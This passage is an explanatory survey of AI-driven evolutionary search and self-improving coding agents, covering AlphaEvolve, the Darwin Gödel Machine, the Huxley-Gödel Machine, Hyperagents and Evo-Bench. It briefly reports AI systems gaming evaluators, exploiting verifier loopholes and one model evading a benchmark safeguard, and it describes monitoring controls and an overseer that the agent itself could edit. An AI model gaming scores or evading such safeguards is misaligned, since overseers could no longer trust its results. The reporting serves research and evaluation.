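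AlphaEvolve's method also needed complex numbers. A month later, Dumas and his colleagues (2025) transformed it into a version that uses ordinary fractions, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*.

The best known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices still uses 48 multiplications (University of Lille, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*). Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as an unsolved problem. An earlier DeepMind system reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that any shorter method must differ from one particular 48-term version in at least 13 terms, so small changes to that version cannot produce a 47-term method.

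For very large matrices, other methods are faster. They are compared by their exponent, which describes how the work grows with matrix size. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, using AlphaEvolve to refine an optimization algorithm that people had designed. Two months later, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, presented OpenAI's much larger improvement, to 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November arguing that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and that a computer has checked only part of the proof. If the whole proof holds, no method can have a lower exponent. It would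 still be open whether 47 multiplications are enough for a 4×4 matrix, because the exponent doesn't determine the number needed for a particular size.

### Other mathematical records

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it raised the lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping.

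For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve also evolved search programs. Each program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The programs selected early made large gains from poor starting points, while those selected later specialized in fine adjustments. The whole sequence of programs therefore produced the record construction, and the last program might do badly if it started from nothing.

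Several of the records have since fallen. The problems in this table concern how much functions or sets overlap when one is shifted against another:

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | AgentDiscover, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.38077 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50274 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.96275 |
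| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4581 | 1.4557 | 1.4556 |

AgentDiscover, a later system, could search the web while working on the first two inequalities, so it may have built on other people's published constructions.

### Data-centre scheduling and the Gemini kernel

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors can't take more jobs, and the processors stand idle. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines available for a job. If c is the job's share of a machine's free processing capacity and m is its share of the free memory, the winning function is:

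score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg chooses the first machine because its score is higher. The job uses equal shares of that machine's free processors and memory, so it doesn't leave a lot of memory stranded.

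The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, deployed it, and measured the effect across its data centres. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a formula of a few lines.

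The other major engineering result is a faster *kernel*, a low-level program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the sizes, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to guide the search and the other half as a held-out test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which suggests that the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously spent months on such work.

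Google itself reported both the scheduling and kernel figures. Later systems have been applied to similar public tasks. For example, AgentDiscover reached a runtime of 2,080 microseconds on a graphics-chip kernel called TriMul, compared with 2,198 for TTT-Discover.

All of these problems had unusually convenient evaluators. A 4×4 multiplication method is correct if it satisfies 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly. Borg had already confirmed that every machine on its list could run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but could not assign the job to a machine unable to run it. Changing the tile sizes affects a kernel's speed, which can be timed, but not the operation it performs. In each case, the designers had limited the ways a high score could be wrong, although some of AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited loopholes in other mathematical verifiers.

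Correctness was harder to guarantee when AlphaEvolve edited compiled code for attention, a central operation in language models. The edits made the main kernel 32% faster, but they could have changed its output. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. These tests could have missed an error on a rare input, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

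Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time from the matrix multiplication search, with three runs for each version. In the version without evolution, the model always edited the original program. Other versions lacked background material, evolving instructions or the stronger model, or could edit only one function. Performance dropped in every case. Evolution and background material also helped in the kissing-number search. The white paper plots these results without giving exact values, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. In the later comparison at equal token counts, evolution's advantage over fresh attempts was small on most tasks.

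### Open versions and successors

OpenEvolve (2025) is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve and the usual baseline for newer systems. Its successors mostly change the rules that decide what the model sees. This table draws on descriptions in *AgentDiscover* and by Peng and colleagues:

| System | What it does or changes |
|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Uses a MAP-Elites grid and islands; makes one model request per candidate |
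| ShinkaEvolve | Rejects candidates that resemble earlier ones; sends more requests to whichever model has been producing better edits |
| AdaEvolve | Adjusts how widely each island explores, how much effort each island gets, and when to give the model new guidance |
| EvoX | Evolves the search strategy as well: when progress stalls, it replaces the rules for choosing parents, examples and types of edit |

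EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve have published scores on the same 11 tasks, each using Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 100 candidates. None of the three is clearly the best. EvoX scored highest on six tasks, ShinkaEvolve on two and OpenEvolve on two, with a tie on the last. *AgentDiscover* also cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets. In that comparison, no strategy was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last.

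Such rankings are harder to trust because results vary by chance from run to run. Yan and colleagues ran OpenEvolve ten times on the same task, recovering an equation from data, and the worst run's error was more than a thousand times the best run's.

Other work changes the information available to the model. *EVODUET* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added web search to OpenEvolve and evolved the search queries along with the programs. It measured how much of the gap between the initial program and the best published one each run closed. Across 21 tasks, adding web search in this way raised that figure from 61.3% to 82.3% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 74.1% to 78.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not benefit, and often ignored the methods it found or implemented them wrongly. Giving a model an ordinary search tool instead of evolving the queries worked poorly.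 In one test, 88% of the pages the tool returned had appeared earlier in the run.

### Coding agents that run the search

In all of these systems, a fixed program runs the search and prompts the model for one edit at a time. Since 2026, some researchers have given more of the work to coding agents, which can run experiments and decide what to try next.

AgentDiscover removes the fixed search rule altogether. Its agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and proceeds as follows:

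1. It queries a database that records every earlier idea and candidate, how they are related, and the lessons from past sessions.
2. It plans and runs its own experiments, and writes new tools if it needs them.
3. It submits a candidate to a separate server, which runs the evaluator out of the agent's reach.
4. The server returns the score with a short message about the state of the search, and the agent continues.

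The agent can still use the classical methods. For example, a single query for the best candidate under each idea reproduces MAP-Elites. When the agent gets stuck or processing its history takes a lot of compute, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent then starts with the same database but none of the old conversation. An optional *meta agent* reads the transcripts between sessions and writes advice for the next agent.

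On the 11 shared tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every other system that used the same model. Its programs would have placed first in seven past AtCoder contests, in which people compete to write the best approximate solutions to optimization problems. On an Anthropic exercise in speeding up code for a simulated processor, it got the code down to 1,016 cycles for $25 in model usage. EvoX, the best of the other systems, got it down to 1,098 cycles for $118.

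Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. *AgentDiscover* offers better evidence for the meta agent. The researchers ran five searches, copied each one at three points and gave the meta agent's advice only to the 15 copies. The next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of the copies, compared with 33% when the original search continued from the same point. Four agents running in parallel found good solutions sooner, but not at a lower cost.

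AgenticEvolve keeps the islands and the MAP-Elites grids but puts a coding agent in charge of each island. The agent can write and run its own tests between official evaluations. Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of these tests by comparing AgenticEvolve with an otherwise identical version that couldn't run them.

One task was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must choose a bin for each. The table shows how far the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum on hidden test cases, averaged over five runs, with the cost of a run in brackets:

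| Model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

The benefit came from the experiments, since the agents did about as well as OpenEvolve without them. On a standard set of cases that the search had not used, AgenticEvolve's programs exceeded the minimum by 2.9–4.1%, compared with 5.3% for a rule that FunSearch had evolved. The cost of the improvement varied by model, and with GLM, AgenticEvolve was no better than OpenEvolve at equal cost on this task.

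One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The agent started with the standard rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. It generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which could take no more items because no item was smaller than 20. It then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount left would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that favoured placements expected to reduce this waste. The excess on the hidden cases fell from 6.55% to 5.39% in a single official evaluation.

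Experiments also helped with recovering scientific equations from data. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 of 12 equations, sometimes with negligible extra terms, while the version without experiments recovered six. Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per equation. For a model of population growth with a periodic component, the standard fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency. AgenticEvolve's agents tried a range of frequencies themselves, found the right one and wrote it into the program.

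As agents take on more of the search, it becomes harder to review. An engineer can read AlphaEvolve's selection rule before a run begins, but the agent in AgentDiscover makes and revises its strategy as it goes, so the reasons for its choices are scattered through long transcripts. During a run, the meta agent is the regular reader of those transcripts. The researchers have not yet analysed which strategies their agents used.

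## Evolving agents, including agents that edit their own code

The coding agents in AgentDiscover and AgenticEvolve improve other programs while their own code stays the same. A search can also treat the agent itself as the candidate. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The search keeps θ fixed and produces a series of scaffolds Σ₀, Σ₁, Σ₂, …. Reading a scaffold's code can't establish that the new agent will perform better, so the search has to test the agent.

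### Fixed designers and self-editing agents

The simpler arrangement uses one agent to design others. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a *meta agent* writes the code of new agents as part of the usual search loop. It describes each idea in words before writing the code, and reviews each draft twice to check that the design is new. If the code fails with an error during evaluation, the meta agent revises it up to five times. The meta agent only has to write one function, because the surrounding program supplies basics such as calls to a language model.

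*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) identifies the same cycle of sampling, evaluating and repeating in several other systems. The meta agent in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* never changes, so even if the search produced an agent unusually good at programming, that agent would not help write the next one.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) used the same agent as both designer and design. Their system, SICA, starts with one coding agent and tests it on a set of benchmarks. The best agent so far then reads the archive, picks an improvement and makes it in its own code. An edit that makes the agent a better programmer may also improve its later edits.

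SICA ranks agents by a utility that combines the share of tasks solved with the cost and time per task:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and a task's utility is halved if it runs past 300 seconds. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks, averaging $2 and 120 seconds per task, with no timeouts. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. A second agent solves 60% but averages $4 and 180 seconds, so its utility is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. The first agent makes the next edit, even though it solves fewer tasks.

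The first SICA agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Later versions added tools that edit part of a file, and the ninth iteration added a tool that finds where a piece of Python code is defined. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real problems that users reported in open-source software, and people have checked the tasks in the Verified version. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44% at iteration 12, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about seven points from chance alone. The overall rise is much larger than that, but many differences between neighbouring versions are not.

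A second run, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. o3-mini, the reasoning model inside the agent, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the first agent averaged 76%. The agent often passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps added later interrupted a model that had already learned to reason.

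SICA also has an *overseer*, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default. The overseer can send the agent a message, or stop the agent if it is stuck or has strayed from the task. The overseer's code is part of the scaffold, so the agent can edit it too.

### Proofs and benchmarks

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains how it works. One part of the machine searches for formal proofs that a rewrite would increase the machine's expected utility, meaning its average success at a given goal. When it finds a proof, it makes the change permanently. The calculation includes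 the time the machine could have spent on its goal instead of looking for proofs.

Nobody can supply such proofs for a language-model agent in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool that seems sure to help a coding agent. Its effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tries each change and measures the result on a benchmark.

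Testing changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help makes self-editing practical, but it weakens the guarantee, because a benchmark score covers only a sample of tasks and a proof would cover everything in the machine's definition of utility. The DGM also relaxes the rule for accepting changes by letting a new agent enter its archive with a lower score than its parent's, as long as the new agent can still edit code.

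*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the DGM in a line of work that began with Gödel Agent, which changes its own functions while running. The survey also includes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first DGM agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In the SWE-bench experiment, DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit the scaffold.

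**Choosing a parent.** The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of children that can still edit code, its weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%. The second halves the weight after one child and cuts it to a third after two. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. In this invented archive, the second-best agent is the most likely parent:

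| Agent | Score | Children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35% |

Every agent with less than a perfect score keeps some chance of being selected, so the search can return to an old design long after better ones have appeared.

To analyze a task that the parent failed, the system gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the record of the attempt, the parent's code and attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The parent never saw these tests while working on the task and had to write its own. The system prompts o1 for one improvement that would help on any software project, not a fix for this particular task.

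**Proposing a feature.** The model lists possible improvements, chooses one and describes it as an issue report like those programmers file on GitHub. SWE-bench tasks start from the same kind of report, so the parent's next task closely resembles those in its benchmark.

The parent receives the report and a copy of its own code, and implements the feature in that copy. The edited copy is the child.

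The DGM tests agents in stages, using an evaluation cascade like AlphaEvolve's. Each child agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. Promising agents attempt another 50, and the strongest attempt 140 more, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), so they are less varied than their number suggests.

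If the child agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it, because it could not produce a child of its own.

### Eighty iterations

In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent with checked results, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

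The winning agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each task, took earlier attempts into account, and used a model to choose the best attempt. Two agents in its lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent so far would have abandoned that lineage.

A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting scores are almost identical, so much of the gap between the final scores probably comes from selecting agents on a small sample. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be inflated in the same way, because it was also measured on tasks that guided the search.

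The SWE-bench figures are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from September 2026, reports that OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparisons between versions of the DGM are more reliable than the absolute scores, because all versions used the same tasks.

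Zhang and colleagues tested two such versions. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so the editor never benefited from improvements in the evolved agents. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full DGM scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

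They also gave the first and final agents different language models:

| Benchmark | Model in the search | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

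The SWE-bench gains are large, but if the tasks are the same ones used in the search, switching to a new model doesn't make the test independent of it. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold added only about one point, or two to three tasks. Both Claude models did better with the original scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so much of the Polyglot improvement may have come from fixing difficulties that o3-mini had with the original tools.

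Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

The agent could rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language models, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, how the archive was maintained or the instructions given to o1. The agent therefore could not tamper with the official score in the main runs, although Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents gamed the evaluator in a separate experiment on hallucinated tool use.

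### High scores and good descendants

SICA and the DGM are both based on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is a better starting point for further edits. Wang and colleagues tested this on completed searches. For each agent, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score any of its descendants reached.

The correlation was weak, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. On 60 SWE-bench tasks it was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, and on Polyglot it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the DGM. A high-scoring agent could have descendants that never improved, while a mediocre one could have successful descendants. Chance may be part of the reason, since an agent's own score comes from a limited number of tests.

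Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine or HGM, scores a whole branch of the family tree. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a *clade*, a concept that the paper takes from Julian Huxley. HGM adds up every test taken by every agent in the clade:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade

In this invented example, each agent has taken ten tests:

| | Agent itself | First child | Second child | Clade score |
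|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch X | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12/30 = 40% |
| Branch Y | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17/30 = 57% |

A search guided by individual scores would rank the founder of X higher, but HGM ranks the founder of Y higher because its children have done well. The clade score also draws on 30 tests instead of 10, so luck affects it less.

HGM uses *Thompson sampling* instead of always picking the highest clade score. It draws a random success rate for each agent from the range its results make plausible, and picks the highest draw. A branch with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is picked again. Towards the end of the run, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the best branches.

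HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. It assigns one test at a time and favours agents that have done well so far, whereas the DGM gives each new agent a whole batch of tests even if it fails the early ones. HGM creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests run so far. The archive therefore holds about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

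To test the clade score fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the part of each branch that contained its best descendant. The remaining results correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, only moderately better than the 0.41 for the DGM.

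The researchers then ran all three systems from the same first agent with a limit of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved two more SWE-bench tasks than the DGM, so its savings in computing time are better evidence for the method than its benchmark scores. Some of those savings come from running edits and tests in parallel, not from the clade score.

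A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The best comparable agent designed by people scored 39.6% on those tasks, about one task fewer.

The paper also proves that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. HGM only estimates this measure from past tests, so it does not inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee. Any fault in those tests also affects the clade score.

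### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt to turn a failure into a proposed feature. The system can still get better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task and the benchmark measures coding ability. This doesn't carry over to other fields, since an agent that evolves to write better poetry won't necessarily become better at editing its own code.

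*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the code, in a single editable program called a *hyperagent*. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. Later versions can change that instruction, add tools or memory, and reorganize how they analyse results.

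The researchers tested the system in two fields at once. In the first, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In the second, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 iterations:

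| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The last two rows show the comparisons from the DGM paper, repeated with several runs each. The full system's advantage over both is statistically significant, but its lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not. The hyperagents therefore did at least roughly as well as a system whose improvement procedure people had rewritten for each field.

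The starting score of zero exaggerates the progress on paper review. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so fixing the format alone would have raised the score a lot. A more useful comparison is an existing AI reviewer designed by people, which scored 0.630 on the same test. On coding tasks, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, whose fixed prompt was designed for coding. The hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

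To find out whether the meta agents had learned anything general, the researchers moved them to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

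The benefit came almost entirely from the meta agent. Some evolved meta agents built a log that compared scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that an edit had overcorrected the paper reviewer, which was now accepting 94% of papers. The advantage shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, searches starting with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and searches starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experience seems to provide a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that improvement keeps accelerating.

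The agent could not edit the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments it also could not edit the rule for selecting parents, though it did change that rule in preliminary tests. *Hyperagents* gives safety and the prevention of gaming as reasons for these limits, and warns that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them. A reviewer has more to check than with the DGM, because an edit may alter how the agent chooses and makes all later edits.

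### Evo-Bench

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different models, tasks and budgets. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) held these conditions constant to measure how well nine language models improve a scaffold. The model being tested, called the *evolver*, edits the scaffold's code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then uses the edited scaffold to carry out tasks, whichever model is the evolver. Like the fixed designer in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, the evolvers improve another agent's scaffold, not their own.

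The tasks cover web search, office work and general work with tools. The evolver can test its scaffold on 160 visible tasks, with a limit of 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The final scaffold then runs on 448 held-out tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and favoured those on which the generally better scaffolds scored higher. This makes the benchmark sensitive to improvements, but a scaffold might make less difference on ordinary tasks.

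Every evolver improved on the starting scaffold, which could only run commands and submit an answer. These are some of the held-out scores:

| Designer of the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
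| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| People (a separate scaffold for each field) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, 16.6 points. Search counts for two-fifths of the overall score and contributed about 13 of the 16.6 points, largely because the evolver added web tools that the starting scaffold lacked. Office work improved by only 3.2 points. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold beat the human-designed one, but only by the equivalent of two tasks out of 64. Each evolver ran only once, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

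A higher average can also hide a serious loss. With GLM-5.2 carrying out the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max evolved a scaffold that raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

Many evolvers found their best design early and then made it worse. Huang and colleagues traced three of the weaker runs in detail:

| Evolver | Best score on visible tasks | Final score on visible tasks |
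|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 (iteration 10) | 45.4 (iteration 18) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 (iteration 3) | 42.6 (iteration 15) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 (iteration 13) | 45.9 (restored after iteration 20) |

At iteration 15, Qwen3.6-27B introduced a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired the fault but never returned to its best version, and attributed most of the remaining drop to noise. Identical code had produced scores up to 2.2 points apart, which made noise a reasonable suspicion, but this drop was 4.3 points and Qwen didn't repeat the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent its last two iterations testing unchanged code, and only Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version.

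Restoring the best version did not guarantee a good result on new tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code's scaffold scored 45.9 on the visible tasks and 38.7 on the held-out ones. Part of that gap probably comes from choosing a version by its score on the visible tasks, though the two sets may also differ somewhat in difficulty. More time can still help, even when scores saturate early. In separate runs with Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, extending the budget from 24 to 48 hours improved the held-out scores of both.

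The evolver needs to study failures, so it can see the answers to the visible tasks, which would make cheating easy without further controls. *Evo-Bench* uses several:

- The model that carries out the tasks works in a separate sandbox with a read-only copy of the scaffold. It receives neither the answers nor the evolver's notes.
- The scoring code runs outside both sandboxes, and the held-out test begins only after the evolver has submitted its final scaffold.
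- A scanner checks material from the web for known benchmark answers. If it finds a confirmed match, that attempt scores zero.
- An AI auditor reads the full record of every run, including the work of both models.

One of the nine models evaded a safeguard, and the researchers gave the affected attempts a score of zero and corrected its result.

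## What repeated selection does to an imperfect score

Prompt searches, program searches and self-editing agents all make new candidates mainly from ones that scored well. Repeating this step can do harm because the proxy score doesn't measure the true objective exactly. The score also depends on luck, the form of the answer and whatever the evaluator doesn't check, so selection favors candidates that score well for these reasons too.

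### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a general formula for selection in the early 1970s. It applies to anything that leaves different numbers of copies, including prompts and programs. Let z be any measurable trait of a candidate, such as its length, and let w be the candidate's number of children. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

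Here w̄ is the average number of children, E means the average over all candidates, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between a candidate and its children. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to have more children. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of imperfect copying, which in these systems means the bias of the language model that makes the edits.

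In this invented example, longer prompts score better and so have more children, and the model adds 20 words whenever it edits a prompt:

| Prompt | Words | Children | Words in each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | – |
| B | 100 | 1 | 120 |
| C | 150 | 1 | 170 |
| D | 200 | 2 | 220 |

The average prompt length rises from 125 words to 182.5, although nobody asked for longer prompts. Selection accounts for 37.5 of the extra words and the model's editing habit for the other 20.

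The equation has no term for what the designers want. Selection increases any trait that correlates with a high score, whether it is a better algorithm, a lucky choice of format or a bug that makes the function look fast. The equation only accounts for change. It holds for any population, so it can't be used to predict which traits will correlate with the score in a particular search. In an archive that keeps its parents, a surviving parent counts as an unchanged child of itself.

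The editing term can be large. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined it in the records of 121 runs by OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. They used a language model to sort every edit into nine types. The most common type only changed numerical settings. Edits that restructured the program had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds, but the models made both less often. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted from the same lineage, typically five iterations earlier.

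Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical searches and used a standard tuning method to adjust their numbers without changing their structure. With 24 tries per program, this matched or beat the final result of the whole evolutionary run in 13 of 15 cases, so the later iterations in those runs achieved little that tuning could not have.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at proposing edits, so a stronger model will not necessarily propose better edits.

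### Selection on luck

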